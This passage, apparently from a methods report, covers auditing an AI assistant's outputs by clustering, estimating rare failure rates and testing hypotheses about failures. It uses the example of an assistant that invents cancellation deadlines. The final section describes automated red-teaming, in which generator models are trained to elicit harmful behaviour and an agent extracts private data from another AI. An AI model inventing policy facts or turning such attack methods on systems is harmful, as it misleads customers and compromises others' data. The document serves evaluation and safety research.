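The available features also have limits. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 had descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the developer, Goodfire, removed many harmful ones. An auditor looking for harmful outputs could therefore be missing the most useful labels. The service accepted no more than 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for most agent transcripts. Finally, a feature might detect a deadline in an answer, but it can't detect that the company's terms don't include it.

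### Using several representations

Giving more weight to one trait leaves less for the others. If the auditor keeps only the features related to deadlines, answers with deadlines will form distinct clusters. But an answer that invents a fee and one that insults the customer will look the same, because neither mentions a deadline. A representation closely fitted to a suspected failure can therefore reveal less about failures that nobody suspects. A broad choice such as "step by step reasoning" is a reasonable compromise, since it removes the answers' subject matter without specifying which groups should appear.

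The auditor can also cluster the same outputs several times, for example by raw text, by a summary of conduct and by the factual claims they make. The resulting clusters can differ a lot. Jiang and colleagues measured how tightly their clusters held together in the space of ordinary embeddings. Clusters made from ordinary embeddings were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random sets of texts, but clusters based on reasoning features were only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter. Someone using ordinary embeddings alone would probably not have found the clusters based on reasoning features.

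Combining all the representations into one embedding is not a good substitute. With three equally weighted representations, each contributes only a third of the similarity, so a group that is clear in one may disappear in the combination. It is also harder to tell why two outputs ended up in the same cluster.

Separate clusterings take more work, mainly reading. Summarizing 10,000 outputs takes 10,000 calls to a language model, which a cheap model can handle. But three sessions that each follow one path through the clusters triple the reading, to as many as 450 outputs.

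A cross-table can reduce how much the auditor has to read. The auditor clusters the outputs once by subject and once by conduct, then counts the outputs in each combination. Among 10,000 answers, for example, 1,000 might be about bills and 500 might give the customer a deadline. About 50 would do both if the two were unrelated. If 200 do, the auditor should read some of those first. The auditor should also read examples of any conduct that appears evenly across all subjects, because clustering by subject would have scattered them.

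The auditor could also change the representation between rounds. Clustering by subject first gives a familiar overview, but the auditor then loses some examples of a widespread failure with every cluster they leave out. If the first round uses conduct instead, those examples stay together, though the digests may be harder to interpret.

To choose between representations, the auditor can run Voorhees's neighbour test with each one on known failure modes, perhaps from an earlier version of the assistant. The auditor should include several unrelated failure modes, because a representation that works well for invented deadlines may be useless for anything else.

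## How rare can a failure be before the method misses it?

Buckshot computes its cluster centres from a small random seed sample, and Cutting and colleagues had an argument for why that sample is large enough. Suppose a collection consists of k clusters of equal size. One document drawn at random misses a given cluster with probability 1 − 1/k, and s draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^s. Since there are k clusters, the chance that the sample misses at least one of them is at most

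k(1 − 1/k)^s

For the August 1990 articles, with eight clusters and a sample of 199, this comes to about two in a hundred billion.

The argument works only if the clusters are equal in size. Each of eight equal clusters holds an eighth of the articles, but the ten invented deadlines in the broadband example made up only a thousandth of the answers. The method can miss a failure that rare if the collection contains no case of it, the clustering doesn't give it its own cluster, or the auditor doesn't open the cluster that holds it.

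### No case in the collection

If a failure occurs with probability p per output, the probability that a random collection of n outputs contains no case of it is (1 − p)^n. With 10,000 outputs, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 will almost certainly appear. One that occurs once in 10,000 is absent 37 percent of the time, and one that occurs once in a million is absent 99 percent of the time. The formula assumes that the outputs are drawn independently. If the auditor makes 10,000 outputs by running 100 prompts 100 times each, a failure that occurs only with other prompts can't appear.

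A model with a billion users will eventually produce failures too rare to appear in a test of this size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. But they have to name the behaviour first, so the method can't forecast a failure that nobody anticipated.

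### No cluster of its own

Each output has an s/n chance of being in the seed sample, so if the collection holds f failures, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about (1 − s/n)^f. The table shows this chance for the ten invented deadlines, with ten clusters and a seed sample of √(10n) outputs. These values are correct only if the auditor keeps all ten failures each time the collection shrinks.

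| Outputs clustered | Seed sample | No failure in the sample | At least two failures in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 316 | 73% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 35% | 26% |
| 100 | 32 | 2% | 89% |

The last column matters because a single sampled failure will usually end up in a group of sound answers that resemble it. Even two or more failures will show up as their own group only if they stay separate from the sound answers until just ten groups remain.

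The improvement down the table depends on gathering the clusters that contain the failures. If the failures were spread evenly over the ten first-round clusters, gathering one cluster of 1,000 would leave a single failure, and the next seed sample would miss it 90 percent of the time instead of 35 percent. In the invented broadband session, where nine failures remained after the first selection and seven after the second, the chances of missing them all are 48 and 24 percent.

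An auditor with 10,000 outputs can skip the seed sample and cluster all of them, but a small group is still hard to separate into its own cluster. K-means, a standard algorithm that repeats Buckshot's assignment step until the clusters stop changing, tends to produce clusters of similar size. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023) describes how the centre of a small cluster gradually moves into the region occupied by a large one.

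A rough calculation shows why. K-means looks for clusters with a small total squared distance between members and centres. Take a cluster of 1,000 outputs that includes ten failures. Splitting it into two ordinary halves, whose centres each lie a distance h from the old one, lowers the total by about 1,000h². Giving the ten failures their own cluster, at a distance d from the old centre, lowers it by about 10d². The failures get the cluster only if d is more than ten times h. In general, f failures among m outputs need

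d > h√(m/f)

If h is 0.2, d would have to be more than 2, but two text vectors scaled to length 1 can be at most 2 apart.

A very small group can also distort the other clusters. *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025) concludes that even one extremely unbalanced cluster can make all the clusters meaningless. If the imbalance is only moderate, a user can discard the small clusters and trust the rest, but those small clusters may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

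### A cluster the auditor doesn't open

An auditor can still find failures inside a large cluster by gathering that cluster and reading the right outputs. If the auditor gathers the cluster containing the failures with probability q in each of R rounds, the failures remain among the gathered outputs after all R rounds with probability q^R. An auditor who reads r random outputs from a cluster of m that contains g failures misses them all with probability about (1 − r/m)^g.

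The auditor may have nothing to guide the choice of which clusters to gather. In the first round of the broadband audit, the auditor reads 50 of 10,000 answers and has a 5 percent chance of seeing one of the ten invented deadlines. Otherwise the auditor has only the digests to go on, and a digest of 1,000 answers describes the 990 or more that are sound. The auditor can favour subjects where an error would be costly, but the failures may be elsewhere. The failure would have to affect about one output in 73 for the auditor to have an even chance of seeing a case in those 50 answers.

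The simplest alternative is to skip the clusters and read 150 outputs at random, the same number the hypothetical session needed for its three rounds. That gives a 14 percent chance of seeing at least one invented deadline and a 1 percent chance of seeing two. For a 95 percent chance of seeing one, the auditor would have to read about 2,600 outputs, which would take 43 hours at one minute each.

The next table compares this with browsing under generous assumptions. Each round splits the outputs into ten equal clusters, all ten failures fall in the same cluster, and the auditor recognises every failure they read. The auditor reads five random outputs per cluster and gathers two clusters after each of the first two rounds, leaving 2,000 outputs and then 400.

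| How the auditor picks 150 outputs | At least one failure | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| Random reading | 14% | 1% |
| Browsing, right cluster gathered by luck (20% of the time) | 11% | 3% |
| Browsing, right cluster gathered half the time | 29% | 13% |
| Browsing, right cluster gathered every time | 81% | 47% |

An auditor who gathers clusters at random gains nothing on average, because every output still has a 1.5 percent chance of being among the 150 read. The failures are more bunched than in random reading, so the auditor more often sees none but also more often sees several. Any gain has to come from choosing clusters well, but a little skill is enough. Browsing becomes more likely than random reading to find a first case once the auditor picks the right cluster about 26 percent of the time. The middle two rows give somewhat too low a chance of seeing a second case, because an auditor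 who read one failure early would look for more like it.

### Filtering and stratifying first

A weak detector can make the failure less rare before browsing starts. Suppose the detector flags 80 percent of the invented deadlines and 5 percent of the sound answers. That gives about 508 flagged answers, eight of them failures. Reading 150 of these at random gives a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one failure and a 74 percent chance of seeing at least two. No choice of clusters in the previous table does as well.

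But the auditor then sees only what the detector responds to. A model's stated confidence could serve as a detector without anyone having to name a failure. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that more confident answers were usually more accurate, but on a test with images all eight models were overconfident, by 10 to 60 percentage points. They warn that checking mostly low-confidence answers under-represents the errors a model makes confidently. An invented deadline stated as company policy may well be such an error.

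A weak detector is also a poor way to count rare failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a detector by its true positive rate t (the share of failures it flags) and its false positive rate u (the share of sound outputs it flags). The failure rate is then

(share flagged − u) / (t − u)

In the example, this gives (0.05075 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 0.1 percent, which is correct. But if the auditor had measured the false positive rate as 4.9 percent instead of 5, the estimate would more than double, and at 5.1 percent it would be negative.

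Sampling by stratum means dividing the outputs into groups, such as subjects or levels of confidence, and reading a random selection from each. Suppose there are ten strata and all ten failures are in one that holds 200 outputs. If the auditor reads 15 outputs from every stratum, the chance of seeing a failure is 55 percent, compared with 14 percent if the auditor divides the same 150 readings in proportion to stratum size. If the failures are instead in a stratum of 5,000, reading 15 from each gives only a 3 percent chance.

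Reading the same number of outputs from each stratum can also make the overall failure rate harder to estimate. When Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 with 200 human labels, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers per stratum and 2.46 with numbers proportional to stratum size. Some strata were tiny, so equal sampling used many labels on them. On other data, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found almost no difference between the two methods, and both had only about 9 percent less squared error than plain random sampling. An auditor who wants to discover failures and also estimate their rate may need a separate sample for each.

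Developers with access to the model can raise the failure rate directly. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, worked with a small model, Qwen3-8B, that they had trained to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. A sample of 2,000 outputs usually contained no failures. They used the difference in next-word probabilities between the original and trained models to push the output in the opposite direction from the training. At one setting, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. From such a batch they estimated the failure rate without this push, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

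Reichherzer and colleagues had specified the failure and written an automatic check for it. An auditor could still browse outputs from an amplified model, where a rare fault might be common enough to get its own cluster. But amplification requires the probabilities from both versions of the model, and it brings out only behavior that training suppressed. The auditor would also have to check whether the real model ever fails that way.

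### Smaller and denser clusters

Asking for many more clusters than there are subjects gives small groups a better chance of getting their own clusters. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) recommends this to counter k-means's preference for clusters of equal size, followed by a step that merges clusters likely to belong together but keeps small, isolated ones. It cites a suggestion of n/4 clusters, which would be 2,500 for 10,000 outputs. That is too many digests for a person to read, so the method depends on the merging step, which may put the failures back in with the sound answers around them.

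Density-based methods look for places where texts are unusually close together, whatever the size of the group. He and Carbonell, in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, start from a guess at how common the rare group is. For a guess of one in a thousand among 10,000 outputs, the program expects ten members:

1. Measure the distance from each output to its tenth-nearest neighbour, and take the smallest of these distances as the radius.
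2. Count how many outputs lie within that radius of each output.
3. Score each output by how far its count exceeds that of its least crowded neighbour.
4. Show the highest-scoring output to a person. If it isn't from the rare group, widen the neighbourhood and score again.

On artificial data with 1,000 ordinary points and ten rare ones, a person had to label three points before reaching a rare one, compared with 101 under random sampling. In a sample of 4,515 space shuttle records, the smallest of seven classes made up 0.13 percent of the data. The method needed 87 labels to find every class, while random sampling needed 512.

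These results depend on the rare group being compact, but ordinary embeddings scatter the invented deadlines. Summaries of conduct might bring them together, but standard refusals and stock greetings would form dense patches too. The shuttle records also had only nine numbers each, whereas a text embedding can have thousands. He and Carbonell found that the method still worked when the guessed frequency was off by up to 20 percent, but an auditor looking for an unknown failure could easily be off by a factor of ten.

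### Reading the outliers

Reading the strangest outputs first often disappoints, even though it needs no guess about how common a failure is. Pelleg and Moore explain why in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*. They imagine an astronomer with a large sky survey in which 0.1 percent of the objects are anomalies, but 99 percent of those are dull, such as sensor faults and satellite trails. The interesting objects may also look fairly ordinary in the collection as a whole. In one test, their program fitted two overlapping groups to 2,000 points in an X and 100 in a small circle. The 35 points it picked as fitting worst were all at the tips of the X, and none were in the circle.

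Their solution was to pick the worst-fitting members of each cluster, taking the clusters in turn. In a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects, a person would have labelled 250 before seeing a member of the smallest class, which had 24 members. The chance of finding one in 250 random picks would have been about 0.4 percent. An auditor who reads two outputs from the edge of every cluster is doing a simple version of this.

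The method isn't reliable, though. In a test by He and Carbonell on artificial data with four rare groups hidden inside a larger one, it needed 1,190 labels to find all four, while random sampling needed 83. A fluent answer with one wrong date may blend in with correct answers in the same way, which is another reason to also read a random output from each cluster.

### When the auditor finds nothing

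Suppose an auditor reads n randomly chosen outputs and all of them are sound. If the true failure rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples above 30. It applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations that had reported no major blood vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

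For 150 sound outputs, the upper limit is 2 percent, so the collection of 10,000 could still contain up to 200 failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent, the actual rate of the invented deadlines, takes 3,000 outputs. The rule also assumes that the auditor would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If an auditor recognises only half of the failures they read, the limit doubles to 6/n.

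Browsing doesn't meet these conditions. The auditor can't divide three by 10,000, because nobody checked most of those outputs, or by the 150 that were read, because those came mostly from clusters the auditor had chosen. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what can be concluded from the labels without random sampling. If 150 of 10,000 outputs are sound and the rest are unread, the share of sound outputs is between 1.5 and 100 percent.

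The rule of three is about failures in general. An auditor who has found some failures can use the Good-Turing estimate to gauge how likely the next output is to show a new kind, though not how many kinds are still missing. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 random outputs and finds 40 failures, of which 34 belong to three common failure modes and six are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next output shows an unseen failure mode is about 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent, and the chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind is about 6/40, or 15 percent.

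Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose using this figure to decide when software is ready for release in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They call it an upper bound because its average is never below the true value. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3 percent and the true figure was 27.7 percent. But individual estimates were at or above the true value only 53 percent of the time, so an auditor with one sample shouldn't treat the result as a safe maximum. If every output in the sample is sound, the estimate is zero, and the rule of three is more informative.

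The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor divides the failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the same reasoning to data from wearable sensors and shows that the share of poorly covered situations grows as the categories become narrower. An auditor who counts "invented deadline for moving house" and "invented deadline for a final bill" separately will have more kinds of failure that appear only once, and so a higher estimate, than one who counts them together.

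Above all, Good-Turing needs random sampling, which many fuzzers don't provide. Fuzzers are programs that test software with generated inputs to find bugs, and many of them create new inputs by altering ones that have already uncovered something. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied such estimates to fuzzers and found that they held up reasonably well even so. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when earlier finds steer the search. The fuzzer might have to run for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they indicate.

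An auditor who gathers the clusters where something looked wrong steers in a similar way. The invented session ended with six cases of one failure mode and no kind seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind would therefore be zero, even though the auditor had read only five answers from most of the first-round clusters. To learn anything about the failures that remain, the auditor needs a separate random sample from the whole collection. Checking 300 such outputs takes about five hours, and if all of them are sound, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent.

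## Do people draw correct conclusions from clusters?

An auditor who finds several failures in one cluster has to work out what they have in common. The auditor might conclude that the assistant invents deadlines when customers move house. This is a hypothesis about the model, and it can be wrong even if every failure in the cluster is real. The assistant may invent deadlines just as often in answers about bills, or the cluster may contain a few unrelated mistakes grouped by chance. The closest controlled test of such hypotheses used photographs instead of text.

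### Describing where an image model fails

Slice discovery automatically groups similar test examples into subsets, or slices, where a model has a high error rate. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who look at slices can correctly describe where a model fails. They trained a small image model to detect everyday objects and chose five for the study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted a photo as a failure if the model missed the object in it.

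Two slice discovery algorithms grouped the photos. Domino computes embeddings with CLIP, a model that represents images and text so that they can be compared. It fits clusters to the embeddings, the tested model's predictions and the correct labels together, and returns the clusters where predictions and labels differ most. PlaneSpot clusters the photos using the tested model's internal representation of each photo and the model's confidence. It ranks clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. For comparison, the researchers also made groups by drawing photos at random from the model's errors.

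Each method produced four groups per object, which made 60 groups. The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the participant saw 20 photos with the model's misses outlined in red and wrote one hypothesis about where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

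To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues looked for more photos that fit it, using CLIP to rank all photos of the object by their similarity to the description. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the description, without knowing the model's error rate on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the 100 photos most similar to "a photo of" the object. The model found broccoli in 88 percent of those typical photos, so "broccoli on pizza" would count as correct if the model found it in fewer than 68 percent of the pizza photos.

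The researchers found at least 15 matching photos for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the other 44. They also repeated the check in two other ways. One compared the matching photos with all photos of the object instead of the typical ones. The other made the same comparison but ranked photos by how much better they fitted the description than the object's name alone.

| Source of the group | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photos | Correct, with the other ranking |
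|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino did significantly better than random errors in all three checks, and PlaneSpot did not in any of them. The methods ranked in the same order each time, but the percentages varied by 26 to 36 points depending on how the researchers found the photos, so the 73 percent is a rough figure. The hypotheses also came from only 15 people, so they are not fully independent of each other.

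### Coherent groups, wrong descriptions

Participants also marked which of the 20 photos in each group fitted their own description. On average, about 13 did with Domino and PlaneSpot, compared with nine for random errors. Coherence, the degree to which the members of a group fit one description, did not predict whether the description was correct. When at least 15 photos fitted, 60 percent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 percent of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

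Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose an assistant has given 1,000 answers about moving house and 50 were wrong, the same 5 percent error rate as for every other subject. An algorithm that favours high error rates might return a slice of 20 of these answers, 15 of them wrong. The slice is coherent because all 20 are about moving house, and a reader who doesn't see the 945 correct answers outside it will conclude that the assistant is bad at that subject.

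Text can mislead in the same way. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) studied a system that answers questions by picking words from a passage. Four of their ten expert participants suspected that the system gets distracted, for example by picking the wrong person from a passage that names several. In 192 of its errors, the system had picked a wrong answer of the right type. But when the passage contained such distractors, the system was exactly right 79 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for all questions, so it was not weaker on these passages.

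Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. The system switched to the correct answer in 48 percent of cases, switched to a different wrong answer in 29 percent, and picked the symbol in the remaining 23 percent. Distractors therefore caused about half of these errors, even though the system usually answers correctly when they are present. An auditor who finds the cause of a few failures can wrongly assume that the model fails wherever that cause is present.

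### Different readers, different descriptions

All three participants wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25 percent of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30 percent of the groups, all three descriptions were different. These figures may overstate the agreement, because Johnson and colleagues counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

People can also interpret the same description differently. Wu and colleagues gave their experts the description of an error type from a published analysis and asked them to find the errors it covered. The share of the system's errors that each expert selected ranged from 13.8 to 45.2 percent.

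*ProxAnn* reports how much people agreed on which documents fitted an ordinary text cluster they had named. The measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. It averaged between 0.55 and 0.71 for clusters of Wikipedia articles, depending on the clustering method, but only 0.31 to 0.37 for summaries of bills in the US Congress. It was 0.80 for a few clusters built from Wikipedia's own categories, so people could do the task when the cluster had a clear subject. Clusters with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes.

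An auditor can test a cluster by asking two readers to describe it. If their descriptions differ, the cluster may contain more than one kind of output, and another scatter could separate them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the cluster contains only one kind, since two readers who see the same misleading sample can make the same mistake.

### What carries over to scatter/gather

Scatter/gather clusters outputs without error labels, so it doesn't tend to select the failing members of a group. If 5 percent of the answers about moving house are wrong, a cluster of those answers will usually have an error rate of about 5 percent. This removes the main cause of misleading slices that Johnson and colleagues identified.

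The problem returns if the auditor clusters only the outputs with low scores or complaints. Those clusters consist mostly of failures, so they can't show how often the model succeeds on the same subject. The auditor then needs to go back to the full collection before concluding where the model fails.

The percentages from the image study don't apply to auditing written answers either. In that study, red outlines marked every failure, and participants could take in a photo at a glance. An auditor has to read each answer, compare it with a reference and notice the error, usually in a cluster where most answers are correct.

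The warning about coherence probably applies even more strongly to scatter/gather, since the algorithm is designed to make clusters coherent, whether the answers in them are right or wrong. Readers are also likely to disagree about what the clusters show. *ProxAnn* found such disagreement in text clusters, even though its readers only had to name a subject.

### People reading many model outputs

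Studies with language models have mostly counted what people noticed, without checking whether those observations were true. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024), 24 graduate students compared 25 responses from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4 and listed as many differences as they could in ten minutes. One interface showed the responses as a plain list, while the other could highlight matching phrases, unusual words, and groups of similarly worded sentences in similar positions in the responses.

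The students listed significantly more differences with the second interface. They also spent longer on the task, 9.7 minutes instead of 8.8, and those who spent longer tended to list more. The interface may have helped partly by keeping them interested. In an easier task with only nine responses, it had no clear effect. The two models are now outdated, but people still have to compare long, very similar texts.

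One student skipped the rest of a sentence when the highlighting showed that it resembled an earlier one. This saves time, but an auditor who did the same would miss an invented deadline in a standard sentence. Another student looked at the unhighlighted text because it was probably unique to that response. An auditor could quickly find odd answers within a cluster this way.

*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that splits outputs into fragments. It shows a language model's verdict on each relevant fragment and groups fragments that serve the same purpose, such as creating suspense, even if their wording differs. Ten people with experience of language models looked for problems in short horror stories and advertisements, and in the model's grading of them. They had 15 minutes with Evalet and 15 minutes with a version that gave one verdict per output.

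| Average per participant | Verdicts on fragments | Verdicts on whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the grading | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Problems found in the outputs | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Confidence in being able to fix the output problems (out of 7) | 5.1 | 3.0 |

The paper's main result, in the first row, is that people found 48 percent more cases where the grading was inconsistent or didn't match their own judgement. They found fewer problems in the outputs, which matter most to an auditor, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some participants said the fragments made them lose sight of the whole text. Both versions had a map with clusters, so the experiment doesn't show whether clusters help. Kim and colleagues counted the problems people listed but didn't compare them with a known set of faults.

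No study of slice discovery since 2023 appears to have checked whether people's descriptions of slices were correct. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four specialists which of two tools they preferred, and all four chose the new one on every criterion. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tests the algorithm by measuring how closely each slice matches a known group of errors.

### Clusters that look bad by chance

Some clusters contain more failures than others purely by luck. Suppose 2 percent of all outputs are failures, and the failures have nothing to do with how the software groups the outputs. A cluster of 50 then contains one failure on average. The probability that it contains exactly j failures is

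C(50, j) × 0.02^j × 0.98^(50 − j)

where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from 50. Adding up the results for zero, one, two and three failures gives 98.2 percent, so the chance of four or more is 1.8 percent. An auditor who reads 100 such clusters in full can expect about two of them to have a failure rate of at least 8 percent, four times the average, for no reason at all.

| Failures in a cluster of 50 | Chance for one cluster | Chance of at least one such cluster in 100 |
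|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7.8% | over 99.9% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 83% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 27% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | 5% |

*iSEA* (2022), a tool for analysing errors in language systems, applies a significance test to each group with a high error rate to rule out chance. By the usual 5 percent standard, a single cluster with four failures would pass. But an auditor who has looked at 100 clusters would need to find six failures in one of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation. As Sarma et al. (2024) point out about charts, the more views of the data an analyst generates, the more likely it is that noise in one of them will look like a finding. An auditor who clusters the same outputs in several ways has to count every cluster from every clustering, including those that looked fine.

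Reading only five outputs per cluster makes it even easier to be misled. In a session with 30 clusters, about three will show at least one failure by chance, even though one failure in five looks like a failure rate of 20 percent. Two failures in five are better evidence, because that happens by chance in only 0.4 percent of clusters, so only about one session in nine will contain such a cluster.

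People are not naturally good at allowing for multiple comparisons. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues had people explore artificial data in which the real patterns were known. More than 60 percent of the insights people reported were false. The participants looked at charts, and no comparable figure exists for people reading model outputs.

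Four failures that share a cluster by chance are still worth reporting, but they may be unrelated mistakes. An auditor who expects them to have something in common will often see a pattern even when there is none.

### Confirming a suspected failure mode

The auditor should first write down the hypothesis as a condition and a fault. In the broadband example, the condition is "the customer is moving house" and the fault is "the answer gives a cancellation deadline that isn't in the terms". *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists other things to decide before analysing errors, including what counts as an error, how many outputs to read, how to sample them, and how many people will judge them.

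Writing down the expected result beforehand may also help. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, showed people scatterplots, some of which contained misleading patterns. Those who first drew the relationship they expected made 21 percent more correct inferences and 12 percent fewer false discoveries. An auditor could estimate how many of the next 100 answers will contain the fault before reading them.

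The auditor then collects fresh outputs that meet the condition, whether or not they contain the fault. The original failures can't count towards the result, because they are the reason for the test. Suppose the overall failure rate is 2 percent and the auditor decides in advance to accept the hypothesis if at least six of 100 fresh outputs fail. If the condition makes no difference, this will happen only 1.5 percent of the time. If the true rate under the condition is 8 percent, the test will detect the difference 82 percent of the time. If the true rate is 4 percent, it will do so only 21 percent of the time, so detecting smaller differences requires more outputs.

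How the auditor finds the fresh outputs can affect the answer. In a small trial with five descriptions, Johnson and colleagues searched for photos in two ways and kept only those that matched the descriptions. The model was right about 47 percent of the photos from one search and 30 percent of those from the other. A search that returns the closest matches first may favour unusually easy or hard cases. It is safer to identify all outputs that meet the condition and draw from them at random, or to write new prompts and run them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that tries to find every example that fits a description. The paper treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and the groups SemSlicer finds as a way to test them.

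The auditor should then look for counterexamples outside the condition. If invented deadlines are just as common in answers about bills, then "moving house" is too narrow a description. A more direct test is to change one detail at a time, as Wu and colleagues did with their passages. The auditor could remove the mention of moving from a prompt, run it several times, and see whether the deadlines disappear. Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools retrieve counterexamples, since most existing ones retrieve examples similar to those that suggested the hypothesis. There is little evidence that retrieving counterexamples helps. Koonchanok and colleagues found no significant further benefit from highlighting where the data conflicted with people's expectations, although their participants weren't searching for new cases.

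A second reader can describe the original cluster before seeing the auditor's hypothesis, and if their descriptions differ, the auditor tests both. The second reader can then use the written definition of the suspected fault to mark which outputs have it in a shuffled set of outputs with and without the fault. If the two readers disagree about many of the outputs, the definition is too vague to use for estimating a failure rate.

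Software can do part of this work when an auditor compares two versions of a model. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), one language model reads examples from both versions and describes a possible difference between them. A second model then tries to tell from that description which version wrote responses that neither model had seen, and a statistical procedure limits the share of false discoveries. According to the paper, a hypothesis that passes is a reliable sign of a difference only for the prompts tested, and it may combine several traits that happen to occur together. An auditor who confirms the invented deadlines on one month of customer questions faces the same limits, because the next month's customers may ask different questions, and the real trigger may be something that people moving house often mention,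 such as a date.

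## Does it find failures that automated red-teaming misses?

The developer's own tests may already have caught a failure mode that survives these checks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use automated red-teaming, in which software, usually another AI model, generates inputs meant to make a model fail. Browsing is worth an auditor's time mainly if it finds failures that this software misses. It probably does, because red-teaming software mostly searches for harms that someone has named, while a person reading outputs can also notice harms nobody has named. But nobody appears to have tried both methods on the same model with the same budget, so the evidence comes from individual cases and related tools. Red-teaming can also find failures that don't appear in samples of ordinary outputs.

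### Generator, target and judge

In automated red-teaming, a generator writes prompts, the audited model (the target) answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The generator then writes more prompts like those that scored well.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes a typical version. The generator writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours from a public list. The judge gives a prompt a score r of 1 if it produced the harmful behaviour and 0 if it didn't. Training then compares each prompt with the other 15 for the same behaviour:

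advantage = (r − average of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

If four of the 16 prompts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful prompt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58, so training makes prompts like the successful ones more likely. If all 16 have the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from them.

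The judge therefore limits what the search can find. Suppose a red team tests the broadband assistant with a judge that looks for insults and leaked account details. Answers with invented deadlines all score 0, so the generator isn't rewarded for asking more of the questions that led to them. The team could tell the judge to flag anything wrong, but that only helps if the judge can recognise the error. When an agent looked up the official fix, the grader that Zhong and colleagues tested rated this as routine investigation.

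The operator often also sets the goal. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI red-teaming agent that takes on tasks such as extracting private data from another AI system. This suits security work, where the defender knows what needs protecting.

### When the attacks become alike

The search also depends on how varied the generator's prompts are. Training tends to make them less varied, because a generator that has found one successful type of attack gets more reward for repeating it than for trying something new.

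To measure this, Tava took the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between prompts aimed at the same behaviour, and divided it by the same figure for the untrained generator. For example, a drop in the average distance from 0.30 to 0.19 would give a ratio of 0.63. After 12 rounds of training, with two updates to the generator in each, the ratios in three runs were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, and the success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the prompts became more varied before they narrowed, with ratios of up to 1.41 and 1.66. The test covered only 26 behaviours, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

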